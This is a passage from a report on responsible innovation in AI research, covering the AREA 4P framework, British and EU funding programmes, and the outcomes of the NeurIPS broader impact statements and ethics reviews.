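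Supporters of responsible innovation often drew a grid with responsible and irresponsible on one axis and innovation and stagnation on the other, then reassured their audience that they opposed both irresponsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation. In *Innovation for a steady state*, De Saille and Medvecky (2016) noted that hardly anyone discussed the fourth box, "responsible stagnation". They proposed to fill it with two practices: deliberately slowing, redirecting or stopping a line of products for good reasons, and judging innovation by something other than its contribution to economic growth.

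Their example of the problem is Freecycle, a network of local groups whose members give away things they no longer need. It is new, popular and good for the environment. But if it spread widely, people would buy less and measured output might fall, so policymakers who valued innovation for its contribution to growth would count Freecycle as a failure.

De Saille and Medvecky also give examples of scientists holding back. In the 1970s biologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on the conditions for continuing. One of the organisers later wrote that publicly funded scientists have to deal with concerns about such research early, because once company scientists are involved it will "simply be too late". De Saille and Medvecky's best-known example of responsible stagnation may therefore have depended on companies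 not being involved.

De Saille and Medvecky's main business example is Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company. When it switched to organic cotton, it accepted lower profit margins and sold fewer products. On the biggest shopping day of 2011, it ran newspaper advertisements that described the environmental impact of one of its most popular jackets and urged people not to buy what they didn't need. The company was still worth more than $700 million by 2015. De Saille and Medvecky admit that its customers care about the environment more than most, which gives it freedom that other firms may lack. Restraint can also be good advertising, so a firm that sells industrial solvents could not expect the same result.

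The physicist Richard Jones had already argued against standing still in *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* (2014). He pointed out that more than half the world's population would starve without artificial fertiliser, which takes large amounts of fossil fuel to make. People depend on technology to survive, he argued, but "we cannot continue to depend on the technology we have", so failing to develop replacements would also be irresponsible. David Guston, an American scholar of responsible innovation whom de Saille and Medvecky quote, took their idea seriously but thought that an economy less dependent on growth would need much new knowledge and technology.

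De Saille and Medvecky accept that point and say they don't want people to stop inventing. By 2022, in *New horizons, old friends*, de Saille was describing responsible stagnation as doing old things with fewer resources and finding new uses for what people already have. Jones could support most of that, and "stagnation" is a poor name for it. But Jones worries most that useful technologies will arrive too late, while de Saille and Medvecky worry that nobody has the authority to say a product isn't worth having.

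It is harder to say whether a country can slow some kinds of innovation without becoming poorer. De Saille, Medvecky, van Oudheusden and colleagues (2020), in *Responsibility Beyond Growth*, argue that growth comes from investment rather than from innovation itself, since public spending on research creates jobs even if no product results. Such spending does create jobs, but in standard economic models much of long-run growth comes from technological progress, and paying scientists' salaries doesn't replace the gains from a technology that nobody develops.

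### When a firm can afford to respond

Jones also explains why competition discourages care. Rivals can copy a successful product, so the innovator keeps only part of its value to society. Many famous inventions came from companies with some protection from rivals. Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, belonged to an American telephone company with a near monopoly. When governments opened energy markets to competition, he says, spending on energy research collapsed. Similarly, when one company pays to consult the public, its competitors can learn from the result. Monopoly is a poor remedy, however, because a company with no rivals can afford to respond to people but has less need to.

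Regulation can help by imposing the same cost on every competitor. Jones's example is Wonga, a British online lender that won praise for its automated credit checks. It later agreed with the regulator to write off £220 million of loans to people who could not afford them. A more careful lender would probably have lost business to Wonga until the rules applied to both. But regulators rarely ask whether a product is worth having, although they may consider cost-effectiveness for medicines, as von Schomberg notes in *Why Responsible Innovation* (2019). So regulation may protect a firm that spends more on safety, but not one that drops a safe but pointless product.

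Rules can also prevent firms from learning. One PRISMA company developed surveillance drones with software to blur bystanders, but the law banned autonomous flights over populated areas. The government didn't want to change the law without evidence from such flights, which the company could not legally collect. Van de Poel and colleagues suggest protected test zones with their own rules, provided that somebody also looks after the people who live there.

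Public buyers can reward responsible design without a new law. If a company that makes sensors for frail people consults them and replaces its camera with a more expensive pressure mat, a cheaper rival may win the private market. But a health service could make privacy a condition of its contracts, and the consultation would then pay for itself. This works only where the state buys a lot of the product and will pay more than the lowest price.

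Liability can make foresight worth paying for, depending on how far the liability extends. A firm that is liable for every distant effect, as the nanotechnology code seemed to suggest, can't estimate the cost or insure against it, while one that is liable for nothing has little reason to look for harmful effects. Courts could instead consider what a careful company would have discovered and whether the firm acted on the warnings it received. Managers may still be reluctant to write down a worrying scenario that could later be used as evidence against them, so it would help if the law gave credit to firms that reported problems early and fixed them.

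Investors can block all of this if managers have to put their returns first. In 2010 Maryland became the first American state to create the benefit corporation, which must consider its workers, its community and the environment as well as its shareholders. According to de Saille and Medvecky, investors in such a company can't sue over an ethical decision that reduced their returns, but they can sue if it neglects its social purpose. Managers are therefore free to respond to the public, but the public has no right to a response, because the right to sue belongs to investors. Nor does the legal form protect a company from its lenders. During the 1991 recession, creditors called in their loans to Patagonia and nearly bankrupted it, and its founder has been wary of growth ever since.

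## How has it been used in publicly funded AI research?

Public funders have no competitors to undercut them, so they can pay for careful work that a company might not be able to afford. In AI, European and British funders have placed ethicists inside large technical projects and set up separate programmes on responsible AI. Before that, EPSRC paid researchers to study whether an approach developed for nanotechnology and geoengineering suited computing.

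### What makes computing different

Between 2011 and 2013, researchers from the University of Oxford and De Montfort University interviewed computer scientists across Britain, from doctoral students to leading professors, along with EPSRC managers and people from professional bodies. *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (Jirotka, Grimpe and colleagues, 2017) reports that many interviewees welcomed questions that would help them reflect on their work, but also thought computing posed some difficulties of its own.

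One concern was how fast software can spread. A programmer can write a piece of software and release it around the world, possibly on the same day and with hardly any oversight. In *Why Responsible Research and Innovation matters in AI research*, Weerawardhana, Walker and Patel give a more recent example of what can go wrong. After the AI system Grok was released, people used it to create demeaning images of others.

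Computers are general-purpose tools, and companies and users keep adapting programs outside the laboratory for purposes their developers never considered. Some interviewees therefore thought it might be inappropriate even to try to predict the effects of computing research. They argued that the main uncertainty was about what people would do with the results, and that scientists had no special insight into that.

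Interviewees also described what philosophers call "the problem of many hands", which is close to Beck's "organised irresponsibility". Open-source projects make this problem worse because the contributors may not belong to the same organisation. Finally, systems increasingly merge into one another, so it is hard to say what any one of them is for.

Most of this was also true of CFCs, which had many makers and unforeseen effects. Speed is the more distinctive problem, but a developer who runs a program on its own servers can also respond quickly, by changing or withdrawing it overnight. Once people have downloaded a program, the developer can't get it back. The control dilemma for AI therefore depends a great deal on how a team releases its work.

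Jirotka and colleagues disagreed that anticipation was hopeless. They pointed out that computer scientists have produced visions and promises of the future for decades, mostly without examining them. Researchers could start by asking what future their own project assumed.

### Sixteen boxes

To help with this, the team crossed the four verbs of AREA with process, product, purpose and people. The resulting grid, often called AREA 4P, has 16 boxes. ORBIT's *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT* gives questions and suggested techniques for each one. The table paraphrases one question from each box.

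| | Process | Product | Purpose | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Is the planned method acceptable? | Will the product be socially desirable? | Why should anyone do this research? | Have we included the right people? |
| Reflect | How could we do it differently? | How might people use or misuse it? | Is the research controversial? | Who will take responsibility if things go wrong? |
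| Engage | How can we involve a wide range of people? | What do they think of it? | Is the research agenda acceptable? | For whom are we doing the research? |
| Act | How can the project stay flexible? | What would make the product more desirable? | How do we ensure that the future it implies is desirable? | Who matters? |

The questions on misuse and responsibility are specific enough to prompt debate in a project meeting. The bottom row is weaker because much of it concerns training and facilities, such as an ethics committee that understands computing, and "Who matters?" gives a team little to act on. The grid also doesn't address what would make a team stop, apart from mentioning stage gates among the techniques for reflection.

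### A voice-cloning model

Suppose a university team wants to build a machine learning model that can copy anyone's voice from one minute of recorded speech. Many people with motor neurone disease lose the ability to speak, and the team hopes the model will let them talk through a computer in their own voice. The team plans to train the model on recordings collected from the internet and then post it online for anyone to download.

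The team finds a problem when it answers the questions about purpose. Patients need a copy of their own voice, made with their consent, but the planned model would copy anyone's. When the team turns to the questions about the product, it identifies the obvious misuse, in which a fraudster phones a grandmother in her grandson's voice. It therefore decides that the software will copy a voice only after the speaker has read out a randomly chosen sentence, which shows that the person is present and willing.

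Next the team shows the design to patients and speech therapists and learns that the safeguard is a mistake. Some patients have already lost their speech and have only old voicemails and family videos, so the random sentence would exclude the people who need the model most. The team decides to have a therapist confirm the patient's identity and consent instead. The patients also ask who will control the copy of their voice after they die, which no one on the team had considered.

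In response to the questions about process, the team replaces the internet recordings with speech from people who have agreed to its use. The new recordings cover fewer accents, so the team has to budget for more recording sessions.

The original release plan now makes little sense, because a therapist can't check anything if anyone can download the model. The team publishes its method and test results but keeps the model on its own servers, where clinics can use it and other researchers can apply for access.

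The new plan makes the results harder for other scientists to check, and somebody has to pay for the servers when the grant ends. If equally good models are already free online, keeping this one back will prevent very little fraud, and the team might reasonably decide that openness does more good. The grid offers no method for weighing these considerations, and a thoughtful team might also have reached the same plan without it. But it can prompt a team to ask the questions before the model is online, while all the options are still available.

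### A real project that changed

*Implementing Responsible Innovation* (Stahl, Portillo and colleagues, 2024) describes a 12-month British project to build software that would recognise signs of bullying, drug abuse and self-harm in online forum posts, especially those by young people. A company that offers online counselling supplied the data. Stahl and colleagues interviewed the project team, asked its members to complete an online self-assessment and ran a workshop with cards that prompt ethical questions.

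One question was how to get valid consent online to use posts by children under 13. In response, the team and its partners changed the project's scope so that it needed no data from that age group. They also planned to discuss how to release the academic software openly without releasing the versions of the model that carried a greater risk of misuse.

Both are changes to the technical work itself. But a data protection officer would probably have raised the consent problem anyway, and removing younger children's posts protects their privacy without showing whether the software would work for them. The release was also only planned. Stahl and colleagues helped bring about the changes they report, and they acknowledge that they were not detached observers.

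They had less success with a second volunteer project, which was developing a way to capture how flexible people's preferences are, so that companies could design products to suit more people. The two teams' timetables clashed, making it very hard to carry out a joint plan for responsible innovation before the project ended. The project's members found the exercises very time-consuming for a 12-month project, but later decided the time had been well spent, partly because the exercises had helped them get ethics approval.

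### Ethics inside the Human Brain Project

The European Union tried this on a far larger scale in the Human Brain Project, an effort to understand the brain using advanced computing. The project launched in 2013 with a budget of 1 billion euros and had spent around 600 million by the time it ended in 2023, according to Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project*. EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that continues its work, says that 3 to 5 per cent of the budget consistently went to ethical and societal questions. On 600 million euros, that would be 18 to 30 million. The Human Genome Project's American funder had spent the same share on ELSI.

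The Human Brain Project funded philosophy, public engagement and a Foresight Lab at King's College London. In *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*, Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues (2023) say the lab's job was to anticipate the social and ethical implications of the project's knowledge and technologies. AI was one of its concerns, since brain research could contribute to it. In *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*, Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues consider how a single research project should deal with both the possible threat of general AI to human existence and the more immediate hazards of specialised systems.

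The ethicists also had a formal place in the organisation. The Human Brain Project's *RRI in SGA3* (2021) describes the arrangements in the final funding phase, which included an outside ethics advisory board, an ombudsperson and working groups on data governance and dual use. An ethics director helped run the project, and the head of the RRI work had a seat on the board for science and infrastructure. The ethicists therefore had more standing than the scholars in Fisher's laboratory studies, who were guests, but less than the research councils in the SPICE case, who both asked the questions and controlled the funding.

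The clearest result concerned dual use, here meaning the possible misuse of brain research and new computing technologies. The Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies* reports that, after the ethics and society group published an opinion on dual use, the project responded by setting up a working group to evaluate research in all its parts. *Experimentation, learning and dialogue*, an article by people who took part in this work, concludes that the four AREA steps worked better intertwined than as separate stages. This is plausible, since people often think of a misuse only while talking to an outsider.

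In this case, advice from ethicists led to a permanent body with a definite task, which is more than many ethics programmes achieve. A working group changes who examines the research, but the research itself changes only if scientists then work differently. Spending on ethics at least did not prevent good science. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* quotes a ten-year assessment that found the project had contributed significantly to understanding the brain.

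### "Responsible AI" means something else

British funders later adopted the phrase "responsible AI", which often means something other than responsible innovation applied to AI, despite the similar name. Tollon and Vallor (2025), in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, trace the label to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms began using it for research on making their products fairer, safer and more transparent. Since then it has also come to mean an academic research agenda, an aim of government policy and the broad community working on these things.

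The term "responsible AI" causes most confusion when it refers to a type of product, meaning a system with the right properties. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by RAi UK and the European Trustworthy AI Association, gives a typical list of these properties: transparency, fairness, accountability, explainability, privacy, human oversight and robustness.

Responsible innovation concerns the people making the system, including how they decide whether to make it at all. A voice-cloning model could be robust, protect its users' data and work equally well for every accent, even if nobody had asked whether it should be able to copy a stranger's voice. If a team talked to patients and found that they wanted more time with a speech therapist, it might drop the model, and that would still be responsible innovation.

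EPSRC's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Programme* (2021), a call for proposals, asked for ways to design systems that behave ethically and lawfully and whose failures can be traced to somebody. EPSRC did not want research on "more general" RRI approaches. This was a sensible division because a careful, well-meaning team can still produce a biased model, and a system's properties are easier to test than the quality of a team's reflection.

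The narrower meaning also suits companies that would rather discuss how a product performs than whether to sell it. Tollon and Vallor warn that a company may choose a self-serving definition and use the label to hide bad practice, a tactic critics call "ethics-washing".

### Three British programmes

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, which funded the forum project, had a budget of £33 million. The University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* describes the TAS Hub, run by three universities, as coordinating six research nodes across the country. Applicants for TAS funding had to explain how they would address RRI.

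The Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute at the University of Nottingham had the same rule and reviewed the results with TAS colleagues. Its *HoRRIzon 3.0* reports that the compulsory section made it more normal for projects to consider responsibility. This is a marked improvement on EPSRC's ordinary grants, where hardly any applicants mentioned the subject when it was voluntary. However, some researchers still did not know that help was available, and others thought it had little to do with their kind of work.

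Many of the same people went on to run Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), which, according to the University of Southampton, treats RRI as one of its fundamental principles. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* puts the programme's budget at £31 million over four years. RAi UK's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) later put it at £35 million, of which over £17 million had gone into projects.

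RAi UK's main power is awarding grants itself. The first large grants covered AI in health and social care, law enforcement and financial services, and ways to give the public more say in how AI is designed. RAi UK's *AdSoLve* describes one that aims to turn concerns about language models in medicine and law into requirements and tests that a model can pass or fail. This is one of the better ways to connect the two meanings of responsibility, provided the people affected help decide what the tests measure.

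RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 157 publications, 432 engagement activities and 36 influences on policy, and presents them as "real-world impact". Most of these figures measure activity rather than impact. The number of engagement activities, for example, doesn't show whether anyone had the chance to change a project. The report also says that the programme had engaged 236 companies and 37 non-governmental organisations, a ratio of more than six to one. That may reflect who builds AI, but it also affects whose idea of responsibility the researchers hear most often.

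The third programme, BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), brings the arts and humanities into the field. It is based at the University of Edinburgh and has £15.9 million from the Arts and Humanities Research Council for 2022 to 2028. The team behind FRAIM, a BRAID-funded project, reports that its work informed the AI policies of the British Library and Sheffield City Council, and that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee cited its recommendations. These organisations buy and use AI, so the project influenced customers more than the researchers who build the systems.

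### Work that runs alongside

A common criticism of these efforts is that ethicists hold workshops and write papers while engineers build what they were going to build anyway. Funders make this more likely by separating ethics from the technical work. The Human Brain Project gave ethics its own division, and Responsible AI UK is separate from most of UKRI's AI spending.

That separation may continue. techUK's *First-ever AI Strategy for UKRI marks bold plan to make AI deliver* describes a 2026 plan worth £1.6 billion by the end of the decade, and UKRI lists "championing responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of its six priorities. Making responsible AI a separate priority protects its budget, much as the RRI keys did in EU funding. But a team funded under "advancing technology development" may conclude that it can leave responsibility to others.

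Stahl and colleagues also interviewed 14 people, mostly researchers, in TAS and a related programme, and some of what they heard supports the critics. The most prominent complaint was lack of time. One researcher said that universities set aside time for ethics forms because the forms are compulsory, whereas thinking about outcomes is "something you should do" but is not really part of the job. Another described the short responsible innovation plan in a grant proposal as "funding driven". But a digital health researcher said that advice from a group of patients and members of the public had changed the project's direction.

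The most widely used tool is a deck of cards based on the AREA 4P grid, with one core card for each box. Portillo (2024), in *Responsible Innovation Prompt and Practice Cards*, reports that the team behind the deck had given out more than 300 copies and used them in over 50 events, and that all 61 people surveyed by then liked them. The BBC used the cards to develop its own toolkit. Portillo also writes that sessions with the cards changed the course of several publicly funded projects, but doesn't describe the changes. Many RAi UK grant holders said they had used the cards to prepare their successful proposals. This shows that the cards are useful for writing proposals, but a sceptic would expect responsible innovation to stop at that stage.

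The critics are therefore partly right, but the forum project shows that the work doesn't have to stay separate from the research. Its team expected to revise its plans, having set aside half of its time for monthly experiments, and the company that controlled the data took part in the discussions. This flexibility may have mattered more than an early start. The forum team held its card workshop about halfway through the project and still changed which data it used. The product design team did the exercises at the start, but Stahl and colleagues describe no comparable change to its technical work. Two volunteer projects can't show how often each outcome occurs.

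Stahl and colleagues suggest that research programmes are the best place to organise this support, because a programme can keep trained staff and good relations with partners from one 12-month project to the next. It could also offer help before a project starts, when the most important choices are still open. This seems right, although programmes also end when their funding runs out.

### What 3,287 projects show

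Case studies like these cover very few projects. *Shaping responsible innovation through AI* (Chen, Acur and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,287 UKRI-funded social science projects related to AI. It traces which AI methods the projects used and which concerns about responsible AI accompanied them. The Innovation Research Caucus, a British research group funded by the Economic and Social Research Council, published the study in September 2026.

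Machine learning was the most common approach, and generative AI was among the fastest-spreading methods. Concerns about responsible AI were becoming more visible, particularly about privacy and security, governance, transparency, trust, fairness and ethics. The projects addressed these concerns unevenly, which is discouraging because one might expect social scientists to pay more attention to them than engineers do. Privacy may be prominent partly because the law requires anyone who handles personal data in Britain to consider data protection.

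Chen and colleagues propose that UKRI evaluate projects from start to finish against six principles: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusivity, responsiveness, transparency and equitability. The first four are Stilgoe and colleagues' dimensions, slightly renamed. Earlier proposals to extend the framework had included transparency. Equitability is a useful addition, because a team can follow a fair procedure and still produce something that benefits only people who are already well off.

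However, the longer list doesn't solve the older problem of telling good answers from those that are merely well written. If UKRI adopts the principles, it would learn more by asking each project for one decision the team changed, or reconsidered and kept, than by scoring how well the project describes all six principles.

### When the scientists use AI themselves

Many of the social scientists in that study were using AI as a research tool, which raises questions the original framework did not cover. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) propose an extension called Responsible Research with AI. They argue that RRI mostly concerned the effects of research on society, whereas generative AI also changes how scientists judge one another, share credit and train students.

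They start from three ways AI can help individual scientists but harm science as a whole. First, a hiring committee can no longer tell how much of a paper is the candidate's own work. Second, research may become narrower. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5 per cent. Third, students may skip the practice that would have taught them to do research. In two experiments on learning to program, students who asked a language model for solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more.

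Each problem has a different proposed remedy. Scientists would disclose their use of AI in more detail when the risk is higher. Castellacci and colleagues define this risk as the chance that an error goes unnoticed multiplied by the damage it would do. Using AI to correct the English in a paper would need only a brief declaration, while using it for a statistical analysis would need full documentation. Doctoral programmes would set different rules for different stages of training, for example by having students outline a computer program before AI writes the code. Requirements would also have to be light enough for poorer universities to meet.

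The last proposal is more political. Castellacci and colleagues want scientists to tell funders that AI changes research work without reducing it, so that governments don't use AI to justify budget cuts. This does look like advocacy, as they admit it could.

They match their proposals to the four dimensions, but the fit is loose. For instance, inclusion in Stilgoe and colleagues' framework meant giving people outside research a say, but here it means not overburdening researchers who have few resources. A patient or taxpayer might well have views on how much of a medical study AI should write, but the proposals have no obvious place for those views.

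The hardest part will be getting scientists to be honest about using AI. Castellacci and colleagues report that only 1.5 per cent of medical manuscripts disclosed the use of a language model, and that readers rated a paper 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they knew AI had helped with it. Scientists who disclose therefore risk a lower rating that they could avoid by keeping quiet.

Castellacci and colleagues say what evidence would make them redesign their framework, which is unusual in this field. They would do so, for example, if compulsory disclosure produced no more compliance than voluntary disclosure, or if papers with detailed statements still fared worse in review after journals had begun to require and display the statements. Journals already hold the records needed to check the second possibility. They are also likely to adopt the rules at different times, so researchers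 could compare them, although the first to adopt will probably not be typical.

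## Do impact statements and ethics reviews change machine learning research?

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the organisers of a large conference can change the rules for much of the field at once. In 2020, the organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest, told authors to include a statement of the possible consequences of their work for society. Authors submitted more than 9,400 papers that year. This was machine learning's largest trial of anticipation, and researchers have been able to study the results because the statements are public.

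### A small change to peer review

The idea came from twelve members of the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. In *It's Time to Do Something*, first published as a blog post in 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computer scientists wrote about the benefits of their work and hardly ever about the harms. They compared this to doctors describing a treatment without mentioning its side effects. They also cited the comedian Kumail Nanjiani, who had toured technology companies, asked about the obvious dangers of what he saw, and found that people there "don't even have a pat rehearsed answer".

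Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers "require that papers and proposals rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts", both good and bad. Authors would have to support these claims with citations. As a first test of what was "reasonable", Hecht and colleagues suggested covering any relevant harm that had already received significant media attention. One of their examples is a device that lets disabled people do something without the helper they used to need. Its inventor would have to mention the helper's loss of a job and the user's loss of companionship, and would probably suggest ways to make up for both.

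They argued that reviewers should be very critical of grant proposals for research likely to do more harm than good, because taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. They thought sound papers on such research should still be published, but that a researcher who kept choosing harmful projects should find it harder to get a job or a promotion.

Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can foresee how people will use a technology. They replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits, and that some harms, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on jobs, had been obvious for years. They also predicted that some authors would paste in boilerplate, but thought even this would be better than saying nothing.

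### The NeurIPS rule

NeurIPS adopted a weaker version that required authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes in a separate section, which did not count toward the page limit. Those doing very theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but the call for papers also said they might reject papers on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that these two messages invited confusion.

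Hecht and colleagues had wanted reviewers to insist on rigour. NeurIPS asked reviewers to check that authors had dealt with the subject adequately, but set no standard for the statements. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, conclude that the process in many ways encouraged authors to do the minimum.

Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. According to Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews, a tiny share of all submissions, to a group of ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that their authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic data.

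### What authors wrote

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. Around 10 per cent of authors effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". Opting out was most common in theory (25 per cent) and optimisation (24 per cent) and rare in applied work (2 per cent). Three quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement, although the organisers had told authors they could skip it if their work was very theoretical.

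The longest impact statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Several of the paper's authors had worked specifically on these questions, and small university groups could seldom dedicate people to them.

Authors wrote more about good effects than bad ones. The average statement used synonyms for "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times, and words for strengths outnumbered words for limitations by two to one. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. It can miss benefits and harms that authors imply without using a listed word, such as use in hospitals (probably meant as a benefit) or deepfakes (probably meant as a harm).

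Nanayakkara and colleagues identified themes in 300 of the statements, chosen at random. The most common was efficiency, in 30 per cent of statements, and authors often treated it as good in itself without saying who would benefit. Bias or fairness came up in 24 per cent, reliability in 21 per cent and privacy in 19 per cent. Authors were much less likely to mention the environment (10 per cent), jobs (6 per cent) or misinformation and other effects on the media (6 per cent).

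Some authors described specific risks. One team explained that genetic risk scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry, so using them could widen health gaps between groups. Another warned that its algorithm, which could plan thousands of health interventions at once, might lead clinics to replace community health workers with automated calls and texts.

Some teams wrote impact statements that would fit almost any paper. One asserted that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Another described the benefits of its work, then added that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". The second claim is true, but it gives readers no reason to worry more about that team's method than about any other.

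Most authors left out the details someone would need to act. About 64 per cent mentioned who might be affected, though often they named only a broad area such as healthcare. Only 10 per cent mentioned when, and they were rarely more specific than "immediate" or "long-term". In 24 per cent of the statements, the authors indicated who should deal with a problem, including themselves, other researchers, companies, practitioners and policy makers.

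The requirement got researchers to write about society. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study, which found that open discussion of social benefits or harms was extremely rare in influential machine learning papers. It is less clear how much thought researchers put into their statements. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS, the majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16 per cent had asked anyone outside the team for help.

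The authors also came from a narrow range of places. Two thirds of the papers had an author based in North America, and 13 per cent had one at Google. Three papers had an author based in Africa. NeurIPS did not ask researchers to consult the people their work might affect, so the trial tested anticipation with almost none of the inclusion that advocates of responsible innovation recommend.

### When the statement became optional

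In 2021 new organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that also covered matters such as reproducibility. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. One item asked whether authors had discussed their work's potential negative effects on society. They could answer "no" without risking rejection, and the organisers promised to tell reviewers to reward honesty about harms rather than punish it.

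Any discussion of harms now had to fit within the page limit. The organisers raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page to discuss social effects, but authors could use it for another experiment instead.

Many authors stopped writing about social impact. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found a discussion of it in 768 papers, or 33 per cent of those accepted. The year before, about 90 per cent had included a discussion of some sort. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Liu and colleagues used software that searched for phrases such as "broader impact" and could have missed discussions that used other words. But when they read a dozen of the papers the software had not flagged, they found none that it should have flagged. Similarly, applicants for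 EPSRC grants hardly ever mentioned responsible innovation unless a funding call required it.

The authors who did discuss impacts in 2021 were presumably the more willing ones, and the organisers had asked them to concentrate on harms. Liu and colleagues read 231 of these discussions, a random 30 per cent. In 11 per cent, the authors proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five papers (2 per cent) they had acted to reduce one. In one of the five, the authors noted how much energy it takes to train transformers, the kind of model behind chatbots, and offered their own faster algorithm as a remedy. But a faster algorithm is worth publishing anyway, so concern for the environment may have had little influence on their work.

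Authors more often explained why the harm was someone else's responsibility. In 14 per cent of the discussions they wrote about malicious users, and in 18 per cent they warned against using the work in the wrong setting. Some told practitioners to take "care" without saying how. Others wrote that their paper shared the problems of every other paper on the subject but added no new ones.

Each of these excuses can be fair. Someone who proves a theorem about sorting data into clusters can't control what an advertiser does with it. But if every author in a subfield says that the problem belongs to the subfield, nobody deals with it, which is what Beck meant by organised irresponsibility. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that writing impact statements makes this worse, because researchers who write every year that the consequences are beyond their control may come to believe it more firmly.

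### What the ethics reviewers asked for

The ethics reviews had more influence on individual papers. Under the 2021 rules, ethics reviewers commented on flagged papers and the authors could reply. The reviewers could not reject a paper, but the conference's programme chairs could in extreme cases.

Liu and colleagues studied all 96 public reviews, which covered 50 papers. About a fifth of the reviews dealt with compliance, such as missing details of ethics approval for experiments on people or animals. About 70 per cent raised broader problems, including racial bias, surveillance and data that researchers should not have used. Half asked the authors to identify or discuss a problem, and 27 per cent asked them to reduce it.

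Two thirds of the reviews asked the authors to add something to the paper, while only six asked them to take something out. The requested removals would have changed the papers most. One reviewer told a team to stop using 80 Million Tiny Images, an image dataset that had already been withdrawn. The team agreed to switch datasets and explained that it had chosen Tiny Images only because an earlier paper had used it. Another reviewer recommended dropping experiments that predicted whether people were attractive.

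Authors who replied always accepted at least some of the advice, which is encouraging, but they had good reason to be agreeable while awaiting a decision on their papers. The organisers checked whether authors had kept their promises only when a paper's acceptance was conditional on it.

Some reviewers were lenient for the same reason that authors gave. One noted that bad actors could misuse a type of image generator, but did not think this should block the paper, because the concern was hardly unique to that type. This was fair to the authors, because blocking the paper would have penalized them for a problem shared by the whole field. It also meant that the review of a single paper was the wrong place to deal with the problem.

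In addition to the papers with public ethics reviews, another 215 rejected papers had ethics reviews that stayed private. NeurIPS therefore rejected at least four in five of the roughly 265 papers that went through ethics review. It had rejected about the same share of all submissions the year before, so these figures are not evidence that an ethics flag made rejection more likely.

### Six warnings

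Prunkl and colleagues described what could go wrong with impact statements in early 2021, before the larger studies of them had appeared. They drew partly on a pilot in which EPSRC asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their projects. Most applicants wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

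| Warning | How far it came true |
|---|---|
| Statements would be uninformative or biased | Largely. Most were short and leaned toward benefits, though a minority were thorough |
| A brief statement would trivialise ethics | Partly. Many authors wrote a few lines in under an hour |
| Researchers would resent the task | Partly. Some called it a burden, and others complained on social media |
| The rule would suggest that ethics is an add-on, or a job for individual authors | Probably. Authors wrote a separate section, usually when the work was done |
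| Readers would feel falsely reassured | The studies did not measure this |
| The field would split into camps | The studies did not measure this either |

Ashurst and colleagues checked the statements against this list and found clear evidence for only the first two. They also argue that one year was too short for a fair trial, since authors had little warning or guidance and few examples to follow. This is a reasonable defence of the 2020 statements, but in 2021 authors had more guidance, which included a request to discuss how to reduce harms, and hardly any of them discussed it.

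Prunkl and colleagues suggested several improvements, such as clearer instructions, expert reviewers and prizes for good statements. Most would require money or time, and the conference was already struggling to find enough reviewers.

### An official form of words

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later introduced a compulsory impact statement. Like the 2020 NeurIPS statement, it went in a separate section outside the page limit. ICML supplied standard text for authors who felt they had little to say. It stated that their work had many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

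The stock passage saves theorists from inventing consequences and makes a non-answer easy to recognise. ICML also warned authors that their use of it would be apparent if someone later flagged the paper for ethics review. But the passage also shows other authors how little they need to write. NeurIPS was not much more demanding in 2023, when its checklist asked whether authors had discussed potential harms, but only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper".

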